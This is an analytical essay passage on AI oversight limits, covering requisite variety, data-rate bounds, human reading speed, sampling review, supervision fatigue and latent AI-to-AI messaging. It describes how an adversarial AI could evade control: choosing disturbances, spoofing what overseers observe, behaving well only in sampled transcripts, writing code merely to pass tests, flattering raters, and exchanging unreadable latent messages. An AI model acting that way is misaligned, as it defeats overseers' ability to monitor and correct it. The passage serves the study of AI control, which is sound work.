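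The proof starts from the fact that, for a fixed response, the outcome reveals which disturbance occurred. H(outcome | response) is therefore at least H(disturbance | response), where the bar means "once the response is known". Knowing the response cannot increase average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(outcome) is at least H(outcome | response). H(disturbance | response) equals H(disturbance) minus the information that the response carries about the disturbance, which cannot exceed the response's own entropy. Having many responses is therefore not enough, because they reduce variation only if they carry information about the disturbance. A controller that has eight responses but cannot observe the disturbance still leaves all 3 bits of variation.

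*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, states the law more simply: complete control requires the controller's variety to be at least as great as the environment's. This holds only if the environment's variety counts just the differences that affect what is being controlled. A thermostat can control a room's temperature even though the air can be in vastly more states than the thermostat can, because nearly all those states have the same temperature. Ashby's first assumption excludes such cases by requiring every disturbance to make a difference to the outcome.

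A controller also needs fewer responses when more outcomes are acceptable. If people are content with any even position on the dial, two responses are enough. In general, with N disturbances and K acceptable outcomes, the controller needs at least N/K responses. An overseer who wants an AI system to produce one exact result therefore needs far more responses than one who only wants to prevent a few disastrous results.

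### What an observation is worth

Ashby's controller sees every disturbance. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out what a controller can do when it sees less. Let X be the state of a system before the controller acts and C the action the controller chooses. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits that the choice reveals about the state, and it is zero if the controller acts blindly. Their bound is

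ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I(X;C).

Here ΔH<sub>closed</sub> is the reduction in the system's entropy, or disorder, when the controller uses feedback, and ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the largest reduction it can achieve by acting blind. Each bit of information the controller gathers therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy. A longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), specifies that ΔH<sub>open</sub> must be the largest blind reduction across all starting distributions, because an observation changes the distribution the controller acts on.

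A simple example is a coin that is equally likely to be lying heads or tails, and a controller that can either leave it or turn it over. Turning it over without looking leaves the coin's state as uncertain as before. One look gives the controller 1 bit of information, and it can then make the coin show heads every time. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the coin will still show tails one time in ten. In that case the controller gathers about 0.53 bits of information and removes the same amount of uncertainty.

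If a sensor were always wrong, the controller would still gather a full bit and remove all the disorder, but the coin would always show tails. Reducing entropy is necessary for control, as Touchette and Lloyd argue, but it isn't sufficient, because an orderly state can be the wrong one.

The bound also allows control without any information about the state. A controller that can force the coin to land heads up doesn't need to look at it first. Touchette and Lloyd give a hand brake as an example of an action that works regardless of the system's state. A stop button is similar, because cutting the power turns a machine off whatever it was computing, and the person who cuts it doesn't need to know what that was. They do need to know when to cut it, which could take as little as one bit at the right moment. The machine must also be unable to prevent the shutdown, and "off" must be an acceptable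 outcome, which it would not be if a patient depended on the machine in the middle of an operation.

The bound applies to a single act of control. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) points out that the version for many steps is very weak because it leaves out the correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. Judging whether an overseer can keep up over weeks or years requires a different result.

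### The data-rate theorem

The data-rate theorem concerns a system that drifts further from its target unless somebody corrects it. Let x(t) be its distance from the target at step t, and let

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t),

where u(t) is the correction and a is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows at each step. If the controller receives R bits per step about the state, it can stabilise the system only if

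R > log<sub>2</sub>|a|.

*Control Capacity* (2017) gives this rate as both necessary and sufficient for the same system with a small random jolt added at each step.

Suppose a = 8, and the controller knows only that x lies in a stretch one metre long. After one step, the stretch is eight metres long. From a 3-bit message, the controller can learn which eighth of the stretch contains x, which brings the uncertainty back to one metre. With 2 bits per step, it can narrow the stretch only to a quarter, so the uncertainty doubles at each step and reaches 1,024 metres after ten. With 4 bits per step, the uncertainty halves each time and falls to about a millimetre after ten steps.

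Exactly 3 bits would hold the uncertainty steady only if nothing else disturbed the system. Random jolts would keep adding to it, so the rate has to exceed log<sub>2</sub>|a|. With 4 bits per step, the uncertainty just before each message settles at twice the range of the jolts. *Control Capacity* explains the minimum rate by writing x in binary, with the digits stacked from the most significant downwards. Multiplying by 8 moves each digit up three places, so three digits that were too small to matter become large enough to matter, and the controller has to know their values to cancel them.

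Better reasoning does not free the controller from this requirement. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* makes the same point about corrective signals in general. When they arrive too slowly, the problem is the channel, and a better strategy or stronger means of intervention will not fix it.

If the same system takes 50 steps a second, with errors still growing eightfold at each step, the controller needs more than 150 bits a second, well above the rates that experimenters have measured for human judgement. This example illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate about AI, because nobody knows what value *a* would have for a superintelligence, or whether one number would describe it. Still, if an AI system does the same things 50 times faster and its errors compound 50 times faster too, its controller needs 50 times as much information per second. This supports the argument that slow human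 attention is a threat to control.

The amount of information a controller needs per second depends on how quickly errors grow. If errors grow eightfold in a second, a controller that checks once a second needs 3 bits per check. If it checks 50 times a second, errors grow by a factor of only about 1.04 between checks, so each check needs about 0.06 bits and the total is still 3 bits a second. Likewise, an AI system could produce thousands of pages an hour without needing thousands of pages' worth of correction, provided that mistakes on one page did not feed into the next.

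### Stable and unstable systems

If a lies between −1 and 1, errors shrink by themselves and the controller needs no information to keep them bounded. With a = 0.5, an error of one metre falls to about a millimetre after ten steps without any correction. Jolts still disturb the system, but the effect of each one fades. The controller would need information to hold the system closer to its target than this.

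Most systems have many parts, some stable and some not. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) recounts the general result that the critical rate depends only on the product of the unstable growth factors. For example, in a system with 1,000 independent parts, the error might halve at every step in 998 of them, double in one and grow fourfold in the other. The product of the two unstable factors is 8, so the controller needs just over 3 bits per step, and the 998 stable parts do not add to that. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each unstable part also needs its own reliable stream of messages.

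So the theorem also weakens the argument for lost control. A unicycle needs constant correction to stay upright while a tricycle needs none, and the speed of the wheels has little to do with the difference. If developers could build an AI system whose mistakes and unwanted tendencies died out by themselves, people would need very little information to control it, however much it thought or communicated. For instance, an agent that starts each task from the same fixed instructions leaves most of one day's misunderstandings behind, while one that writes its own instructions for the next day can carry them forward and build on them.

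Stability is only partly reassuring. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after a small push but not after one that sends it over the rim. The linear equation describes only the inside of the bowl, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence would stay within the equivalent limits. Stability also makes a system easier to keep in its current state, but control includes being able to change that state. A system firmly attached to an aim that people dislike would be stable in the mathematical sense, and its attachment would make the aim harder for them to change.

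### Variety in people and institutions

Chin and colleagues apply requisite variety to AI more loosely than Ashby's formula does, using it to cover many kinds of capacity. A heating system needs enough power for a blizzard, but it also needs to measure the temperature often enough, since one that checked once a year would be useless however large its boiler. They distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will actually do and what has to match the environment. If an owner limits a boiler to half power to save fuel, its effective variety is lower than its intrinsic variety.

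A powerful heater with only two settings may keep a house warm in a blizzard when a weaker one with a hundred settings can't. The powerful heater would then have more variety in Chin and colleagues' broad sense but less in Ashby's. Chin and colleagues' examples illustrate the idea that a controller must match its environment, but nobody can use them in the entropy formula to calculate how many bits a court or a regulator lacks.

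The examples still indicate that AI can increase the variety of the environment faster than institutions can respond. Fake evidence has become easy to generate, while courts still have to work hard to establish what is genuine. Low-quality scientific papers have overwhelmed the moderators who screen them. Chin and colleagues connect these cases with Brandolini's law, the slogan that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The ten is not a measurement. The underlying problem resembles the data-rate theorem, though, because a court that can examine any one document may fail when a thousand arrive together. In Chin and colleagues' extreme case, AI makes the environment too varied for any human system to handle, so people can no longer pursue the goals they care about.

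AI also adds to the controller's variety, which forecasts of lost control can easily leave out. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has let medical researchers do analyses that were impossible before. People who can't program can now get working software by describing what they want. A court could presumably use AI to check evidence, just as forgers use it to fake evidence. Whether people gain or lose control therefore depends on whether the controller's variety or the complexity of AI systems grows faster.

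A controller cannot always rely on borrowed variety. Klarna, a payments company, introduced an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and dealt with routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its human staff. The company cut its workforce, but service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring again. With the assistant, the company could handle more conversations but solve a narrower range of problems. Individuals can lose variety as well. In an experiment that Chin and colleagues cite, people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. These participants solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%.

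Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI systems more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a fallback in case a system has to be removed. They also warn against depending on a few suppliers. Three companies provided an estimated 88% of businesses' paid access to language models in late 2025, and similar models may make the same mistakes at the same time. If several overseers always respond alike, together they have no more variety, in Ashby's sense, than a single overseer.

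Controllers can also reduce the variety they have to match. An organisation that makes its parts conform to its aims usually restricts what those parts can do, which Chin and colleagues describe as a trade-off between alignment and variety. For example, a delivery company limits its drivers' discretion and loses some flexibility. A shepherd with a dog uses an easier method, controlling only the herd's movement and letting each sheep choose its own path within it.

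### A disturbance that chooses

Results about random disturbances, such as the effect of weather on a thermostat-controlled room, may not apply to a superintelligence that wanted to escape control. It might study its overseers and choose the actions they were least able to counter.

Parts of the theory still hold when an opponent, rather than chance, chooses the disturbances. On the eight-position dial, two responses still leave at least four possible outcomes, because that follows from counting. The argument about the one-metre stretch doesn't use probabilities either. With 4 bits per step, the controller can keep the uncertainty within twice the range of the jolts even if an opponent chooses every jolt, as long as the jolts stay within that range. More general work makes similarly weak assumptions. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* considers every possible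 sequence of disturbances up to a fixed size, and *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) allows a disturbance the controller doesn't know, provided it is bounded over any finite period.

The order of moves matters more. Ashby lets the controller see the disturbance before responding. If an opponent can predict the response, it can choose a disturbance that produces whatever outcome it wants. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a guard passes an entrance every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes to force the door. Patrolling at random times would help, although in Ashby's game random responses only make control worse. The assumption that a good controller follows a fixed rule therefore fails against an opponent that can learn the rule.

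An opponent might also change how the system behaves, which the data-rate theorem takes as given. Suppose the opponent can set the growth factor a, previously fixed at 8, anywhere between 6 and 10 after the controller has acted. Even if the controller knows x exactly, its best correction is −8x, and the opponent can then double the error at every step by choosing 6 or 10. No amount of information about the current state prevents this. A system that can rewrite its own code or recruit other systems might have this kind of power.

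Entropy, which measures average disorder, is also a poor measure of safety against an opponent. A system that behaves well 999 times in 1,000 and disastrously once has an entropy of only about 0.01 bits, so by this measure it is almost perfectly controlled. That might be tolerable if the bad outcome happened by chance in a harmless setting, but an opponent would save it for when it would do the most damage.

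Finally, an opponent may influence what the controller sees. Touchette and Lloyd's bound still holds in that case, but capacity becomes a poor guide to I(X;C), the information the controller has. If a system can make its coin look like heads whichever side is up, the controller learns nothing from looking, even through a perfect camera. Similarly, if a million-word report would read the same whether or not the system was behaving well, an overseer could read all of it in time and still have no information with which to control the system.

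## How much people can read, judge and decide

Few overseers would finish a million-word report. The forecast that people will lose control of fast AI systems that produce a lot of text depends on human attention being slow and staying slow. Researchers' estimates of its speed are very low. How much this matters for control depends on whether an overseer has to read everything a system writes or only make a few good decisions about it.

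### Ten bits a second

The best-known estimate comes from Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech, who argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Zheng searched through about a century of earlier studies and kept arriving at roughly the same figure. The pair ran no new experiments. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the figure is the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second.

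Their example of a typist shows how the calculation works. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 keystrokes a second. If she picked each key at random from 30, each keystroke would carry almost 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader who uses all the context gains only about 1 bit from each letter. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second, while her senses take in about a billion.

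Speech seems to be faster. Coupé and colleagues studied 17 languages and found that speakers of all of them transmit about 39 bits a second. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. People spoke faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites the 39-bit result alongside the lower figure.

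Much of the difference between 39 and 10 bits a second comes from how much context each estimate uses. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it, while the typist's figure allows for much longer context, so less of the text counts as new information. The same choice affects estimates for reading. People read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, or 20 characters a second, which is about 20 bits a second by the typist's measure. Xie and Alanwar report 28 to 45 bits a second but caution that such figures are accurate only to about a factor of ten.

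Critics of the 10-bit figure object to what it omits. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, makes a similar point with arithmetic. Describing 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, ten times a second takes

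14 × log<sub>2</sub>10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second.

This calculation treats every posture as equally likely, even though an arm raised a tenth of a second ago is probably still raised. It therefore gives an upper limit for a coarse description of posture, whereas the typist's figure excludes whatever an observer could have predicted. In any case, checking an AI system's work is a conscious task, and Sauerbrei finds the argument nearly conclusive for conscious tasks.

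Ten bits a second is a high estimate for an overseer, because it describes well-practised actions. A reviewer who studies a request for ten minutes and then approves or rejects it produces at most one bit in 600 seconds, a rate about 6,000 times lower than the typist's. One sound verdict every ten minutes could still be enough to steer a system whose errors grow slowly, because the data-rate theorem shows that the information a controller needs depends on how fast errors grow.

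### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre asks what would happen if errors grew quickly compared with how fast the person in charge can act. He imagines a human chief executive whose rapidly expanding company runs 50 times faster than she does. If she sleeps for eight hours, her staff live through 400 hours, the equivalent of ten ordinary working weeks. If she takes ten minutes to answer a question, they wait more than eight hours.

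In *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark finds the analogy quite persuasive and describes how the staff develop well-meaning bureaucratic ways to route around her so that the company can run in real time. Each workaround spares somebody a long wait, and enough of them leave her with little more than her title, even if nobody rebels.

Executives already hear advice to rely less on human approval. In *The next 18 months of the agentic era*, Wong (2026) warns that approval chains turn a company into its own bottleneck, and recommends steering by outcomes. An article from MIT Sloan says more bluntly that in pricing, supply chains and customer support, human hesitation "is not a safety feature; it is a bottleneck." Companies may therefore choose to bypass people even if the machines never try to.

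People have long directed organisations that do far more than they can follow. In a company with 100,000 employees, the staff work 100,000 hours for every hour the head works, and she doesn't manage them by reading everything they produce. A management book discussed by the blogger apenwarr claims that executives cannot even set strategy, because they have no way to enforce it. Employees follow the company's values first, if only because the company dismisses those who don't. An executive's job is then to check whether a decision fits those values and send it back if it doesn't.

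This is evidence against the idea that control requires reading everything, but it applies only partly to AI. A company can hire people who broadly share its values, and it can usually replace those who don't. Its employees also think no faster than their boss does. However many of them work through the night, they get only one night further with a negotiation or a line of research in which each step depends on the last. Aguirre's staff get more than two weeks further, so their boss can wake up weeks behind on a single matter.

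The harm done by waiting for a person to decide varies a great deal. In an exchange at Understanding AI, a reader objected to an example about corporate investment in buildings and equipment, where a slow decision does little harm. The reader proposed a bodyguard instead, since nobody would want one to pause for a second opinion while an enemy's AI attacked without delay. The respondent conceded that physical combat is one of the harder cases for AI control. In most commercial work a delay costs money. A company can choose to accept that cost, or a law can require it and its competitors to do so.

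People can also reduce the speed ratio by slowing the AI down. *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* proposes this and explores it with a real-time strategy game. It raises the possibility that a model capable enough to notice that it is too slow to be effective would rely more on grand strategy. The slow chief executive could do the same by settling a few large questions that will still matter in a year of company time, which is about a week of her own, and leaving the rest to her staff.

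Slowing a system down doesn't close a gap in expertise. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and must hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to advise him. He could spend a month on each interview and still fail to tell an honest candidate from a good liar. In another piece, Aguirre imagines a perfectly loyal AI whose creator is a potted fern that answers one question a week. The fern isn't in control even though the AI is loyal, because the AI has to make many judgement calls on its own.

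Conitzer writes about humans serving ants, and suggests that people who propose alignment methods may have in mind a much smaller gap between humans and AI. The disagreement about the slow chief executive is partly about the size of that gap. The methods of large companies give some guidance if AI systems resemble fast, expert employees, but if the systems are more like a gardener looking after a fern, it is hard to think of any institution that has solved the problem.

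### Reading everything, or reading a sample

If a company ran 1,000 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 37,500 words a second, at roughly three quarters of a word per token. For people who read 238 words a minute to keep up, the company would need roughly 9,450 of them reading at all times, or about 40,000 employees working 40-hour weeks. Even one agent would keep more than nine people busy just reading its output, with no time to think about it.

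An overseer can avoid this by checking a random sample. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, the chance that 3,000 random checks include at least one bad transcript is

1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 95%.

This result would be much the same whether there were a hundred thousand transcripts in total or a billion. If each transcript has 2,000 words, the 1,000 agents produce a million transcripts in about 15 hours. One person would need about 67 working years to read them all, while reading a sample of 3,000 would take about ten and a half weeks. A team of 50 could read the sample in just over a day.

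Sampling is much less effective at catching rare events. If exactly one transcript in the million is bad, reviewers who check the same 3,000 have a 0.3% chance of finding it. They would have to read 950,000 to have a 95% chance. If they find nothing wrong in 3,000, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 are bad, but there could still be hundreds of bad transcripts in the million.

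The method therefore suits harm that accumulates through repetition, such as careless work or small frauds, and offers little protection against a single disastrous act. It also depends on reviewers recognising a bad transcript. If they miss half the bad ones, they need about 6,000 checks to get the same 95%. An agent that could tell which transcripts the reviewers would pick could behave well in those and badly elsewhere. A check made after the fact can't undo a payment or an attack, although it may prevent the next one.

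### Feedback as a narrow channel

People also have to tell a system what they want. Developers do this partly through human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and mark the better one. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models this feedback as a channel with two stages. What a person wants, U, shapes a private judgement, H, and the judgement shapes the feedback, Y, that the system receives. Everyone can also see some context, S. Neither stage can restore information that is already lost, so

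I(U;Y|S) ≤ min{I(U;H|S), I(H;Y|S)}.

The narrower stage therefore limits the whole channel, and Cao expects that forming a judgement will usually be narrower than expressing it.

Suppose there are M equally likely things a person might want, and the right action for one is wrong for all the others. Let C be the average number of bits about the person's wish that can get through. Let ε be the most that a right action can cost and ε + Δ the least that a wrong one does, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information, Cao shows that the expected loss is at least

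(ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1)/log<sub>2</sub>M),

or zero if this comes out negative. With 1,024 possible wishes, 4 bits of capacity, and a loss of 1 for every wrong action and 0 for every right one, the system must act wrongly at least half the time. With about a million possible wishes, the minimum rises to three quarters.

Cao concludes that adding more labelled examples cannot overcome this limit while the channel's capacity and the number of possible wishes stay fixed. Once the useful information has run out, further training tends to fit quirks of the channel. For example, a system may learn to flatter people because raters reward flattery. Developers have observed behaviour consistent with this, but their observations don't show that limited capacity is the cause.

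The result applies only under restrictive assumptions. The formula fixes how much information the system gets about each wish. In the example, one 4-bit answer narrows 1,024 possibilities to 64, but if the person still wants the same thing a minute later, two more well-chosen answers could identify the wish. The proof also assumes that the context gives no clue about which wish is right. A language model that has read a great deal of human writing can rule out most possibilities before anyone gives feedback. For example, it can infer that someone asking for a soup recipe almost certainly wants soup that is safe to eat. The limit matters most when a wish is new or changes from case to case. It also applies when people haven't yet worked out what they want, because they have little to transmit.

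### When output outgrows review

Some institutions can't rely on a sample, because each case needs its own decision. A patent office has to examine every application, and a court has to hear every claim. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models what happens to them when AI makes submissions cheap. Let V be the number of submissions in a period, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the reviewers' available time. Proper review is possible only if

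V × L ≤ C.

There are signs that AI is already giving people more to review. Across more than two million preprints, researchers who adopted language models increased their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on their field and background. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. Earlier research found that patent examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were, on average, less likely to be valid.

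Naito then assumes that the total load, V × L, grows by a fixed percentage each year, while capacity grows by a fixed amount. Compound growth eventually overtakes linear growth, so the reviewers must fall behind. Suppose an office starts with twice the capacity it needs. If its load grows by 30% a year and it adds a tenth of its original capacity each year, it falls behind after a little under four years.

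In the model, some remedies add a fixed delay before failure, while others slow or stop the growth in load. If load grows 30% a year and capacity doesn't grow after the start, doubling the initial staff postpones failure by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load postpones it by only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles whatever time remains, and stopping the growth prevents failure. Naito therefore proposes capping the load that reviewers accept, measured by things anyone can count, such as pages and claims.

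Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it only where errors can cause severe harm, no mechanical test can settle whether a submission is correct, a person or organisation must answer for errors that come to light, and anyone is free to submit. The conclusion also depends on capacity growing slowly. If capacity grew at least as fast as the load in percentage terms, reviewers would never fall behind, so it matters how reliable AI help for reviewers is.

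A company that supervises its own agents doesn't meet the last of the four conditions. The company itself decides how many agents it runs, so it can keep V × L below C by running fewer. If its review falls behind, it has in effect chosen more output over more review. Whether it would run fewer agents while competitors ran more depends on incentives, as in Vinge's prediction that strict rules would lose out to competition.

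Faster growth on one side is weak evidence by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control, and notes that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate. Safeguards might have started with a wide margin, and a gap that has stopped growing might already be dangerous. Naito's model avoids this problem by specifying where failure begins, but somebody still has to measure V, L and C for a particular institution.

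### What supervision does to supervisors

In Naito's model, review capacity can stay level or rise. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that it can also fall, because supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They connect decades of research on automation with recent studies of agents.

The person who uses an agent usually also oversees it. While doing her own work, she has to follow the agent's plan, its written reasoning, the tools it uses and the results they return, and decide whether each proposed step is safe. Repeated permission requests cause what researchers call approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention to what they approve. Adding more requests can then make oversight worse.

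Even experienced software developers took shortcuts when they supervised coding agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. They were especially likely to rely on the agent when they worked slightly outside their own field, for example in an unfamiliar programming language. Both shortcuts are reasonable with an honest and competent colleague, but they would fail against a system that wrote misleading plans or code designed only to pass the tests.

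Over the longer term, people may get worse at oversight. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch a machine that usually works and take over when it fails, while depriving them of the practice they need to do that well. Mitchell and colleagues see early signs of this problem with AI agents, as developers become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review and then struggle to fix even simple faults.

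The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Several of the findings it draws on come from chatbots, essay writing or older kinds of automation, and some of the evidence about agents consists of users' own accounts. These findings show that supervision gets worse over time when it is done badly, but not that it must get worse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at important points, interfaces that help people regain their bearings, rotating supervisors before their attention fades, and work that keeps professional skills in practice. It is hard to persuade organisations that bought agents for their speed to adopt these measures, because they all take time. MIT Sloan notes that checking a newly deployed agent can take longer than doing the work oneself, and presents this as a temporary delay on the way to near-instant results.

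### Widening the human side

A forum post titled *Requisite Variety* describes three possible outcomes as people try to keep up with a growing AI system. They might think too slowly and lose control, even if the system wanted them to have it. They might enhance their own minds and keep up. Or the demands on them per unit of time might stay constant as the system became more complex, which would happen if its errors died out by themselves.

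Elon Musk favours enhancement, and one of his long-term goals is a direct connection between brain and computer. He complains of a "bandwidth problem", because people think more than they can say or type in real time. His company Neuralink reported in 2024 that the first person to receive its implant had moved a cursor at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for Neuralink engineers using a mouse. That is an enormous gain for somebody who is paralysed, but an overseer with working hands would have been slightly faster with the mouse. Newer devices may well have done better.

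A magazine review quoted by MindBlog (2025) predicts that Musk would probably be disappointed even if he succeeded in building a faster link between brains and computers. If people remember, decide and imagine at about 10 bits a second, a faster link would not help them communicate more. Paradromics also doubts that people are limited by their input and output, even though it makes brain-computer interfaces. Its estimate of how much information posture can convey suggests that the body can express far more than the conscious mind supplies.

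Sending information into the brain faster seems no more promising. The human retina already sends roughly 10 million bits a second, according to an estimate that Xie and Alanwar cite, so an overseer's eyes can deliver text about a million times faster than she can act on it. If an implant sent transcripts directly to her brain, she would still need the same ten minutes to think before approving a request, because the stage in which she forms a judgement, in Cao's terms, would be as narrow as before.

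The objection assumes that the slow part of thinking will stay slow. Zheng and Meister describe the limit but cannot explain it, and someone may eventually find a way to raise it. At present, the obvious way to give an implant more to transmit would be to have a connected computer do some of the judging. The overseer would then still have the problem of telling whether the computer's judgement was sound.

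## Communication between AI systems

AI systems can exchange information without waiting for a person to read it. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that this gives digital minds an enormous advantage over human ones. His argument is a good explanation of why AI systems may accumulate far more knowledge than people. It is less relevant to control, which also depends on whether anyone can check the messages the systems exchange and whether the systems would act together against people.

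### Copies that pool what they learn

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes thousands of identical copies of a network, each learning from different data. Each copy works out how it would change its weights, and all the copies then adopt the average of the proposed changes. If w is one weight and Δ<sub>1</sub> to Δ<sub>n</sub> are the proposals of n copies, then

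w<sub>new</sub> = w + (Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>n</sub>)/n.

If three copies propose +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, for example, all three raise the weight by 0.1.

Averaging works because each connection does the same job in every copy. Two human brains have no matching connections to average, so a teacher has to put knowledge into words and the pupil has to rebuild it. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that Hinton called this "a long, painful process" at a 2023 conference.

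In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits. At 39 bits a second, speech would take about 800 years to convey that much. In his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he writes that the copies are millions of times better than people at sharing information.

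The update is a trillion bits, but the copies may have learned much less. A copy that reads a 100,000-word book takes in about 600,000 bits of new text, if each character carries about 1 bit, as in the estimate for the typist. Even a very large weight change can't contain more information about the book than the book does. A person could read the same book in about seven hours. The copies' advantage is that 10,000 of them can read 10,000 different books at once and pool the results, while one person would need about 35 years of full-time reading to get through them.

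In OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean critic objects that today's language models learn mainly while developers prepare a new version, not in real time from their conversations. When a chatbot seems to have learned something about a user, it has usually stored text that software adds to the next prompt, and the model's weights do not change. The critic adds that updates from different copies may push the same weight in opposite directions.

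Averaging deals with such conflicts, although opposite lessons may cancel out. The point about real-time learning is correct, so what one chatbot is told in the morning doesn't reach every other copy by the afternoon. But this doesn't affect Hinton's claim that pooling during training gives chatbots thousands of times more knowledge than any one person has.

Faster learning would threaten control if it made a system's errors grow faster than people could correct them. During training, however, developers choose the data, average the copies' changes and can test the new model before releasing it. They have only one set of weights to test, however many copies contributed, so anything they find or miss in one copy is present in all of them. A system whose copies kept learning after release and pooled their changes every few minutes would be much harder to control, regardless of the size of each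 update, because nobody would have time to test each new version.

Hinton expects control to be difficult, but for other reasons. Brown reports Hinton's worry that systems able to set their own subgoals will find that gaining control helps with almost any goal, and that they will be very good at manipulating people. Hinton writes in his abstract that people would probably be unable to stop a digital superintelligence if it ever wanted to take control. He therefore thinks the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to. This argument depends on a system's goals and capabilities, so it would apply equally to a single superintelligence with no copies to talk to.

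### Messages without words

Once developers have released a model, its copies usually share information by exchanging text. To write a token, a language model computes a set of numbers called a latent state, converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one. A second model reads the token and converts it back into numbers. Latent communication skips the token and passes the numbers directly. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares eighteen methods of doing this by what the sender transmits, how it fits the receiver, and how the receiver uses it.

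Suppose one model has read a long contract and another has to draft a reply. The first could send any of three things:

- **Embeddings**, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter a model. The sender can blend them. If it thinks the deadline is probably Tuesday but possibly Thursday, it can send a weighted mixture of the two words.
- **Hidden states**, the lists of numbers that come out of the model's layers, its successive stages of computation. They reflect the surrounding text as well as the current word.
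- **A key-value cache**, which is the record a model keeps, at every layer and for every token so far, to avoid processing the text again. A receiver with this cache can continue as though it had read the contract itself.

Two copies of the same model need no translation, because the same numbers represent the same thing in both. Different models usually need a small additional network trained to convert one model's numbers into the other's. Matching the dimensions isn't enough, because lists of the same length can encode different features. Developers also have to decide where the message enters the receiving model. Some methods feed the output of the sender's last layer into the receiver's first layer, while others connect each layer to its counterpart.

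Finally, the receiver has to combine the message with its own work. It can treat the incoming states as extra words in its prompt, place the sender's cache before its own, or add the sender's numbers to its own. Some methods train the receiver to pick out the useful parts of messages from several senders. Mistakes at this stage can be hard to trace. Liu warns that stale or malicious numbers from one session can affect later ones without leaving a record that a person can read.

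### What the large numbers measure

A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens equals 2<sup>17</sup>, so each token can carry at most 17 bits. A latent state consisting of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has a capacity of

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits,

or about 3,900 times as much. Liu gives similar figures of 15 to 17 bits for a token and more than 40,000 for a hidden state.

A cache is even larger. If a model has 32 layers and stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer for every token, its cache holds about a million bits per token. The cache for a 1,000-token document then takes up about 131 megabytes, while the text itself needs at most about 2.1 kilobytes.

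All of these figures measure raw capacity, not how much the receiver learns from a message. If the sender knows only the answer to one yes-or-no question that the receiver doesn't, a 65,536-bit state can give the receiver at most 1 bit of new information about that answer. The comparison with a single token is also a little unfair to text, as Liu recognises, because a sender can use more than one token. For example, it can write "probably Tuesday, possibly Thursday" to express uncertainty that a single word would lose.

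Capacity also has a cost. Liu's condition for latent communication to save time is

t<sub>saved</sub> > t<sub>setup</sub> + S/B + t<sub>align</sub> + t<sub>inject</sub>,

where S is the size of the message, B is the speed of the connection, and the other terms on the right are the times needed to set up the transfer, translate the message and insert it. Over a link of one gigabit a second, the 131-megabyte cache would take about a second to arrive, possibly longer than the receiver would need to read the document. Over a link a hundred times faster, it would take about a hundredth of a second. Large latent messages therefore make most sense between models in the same data centre.

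### How much of the message gets through

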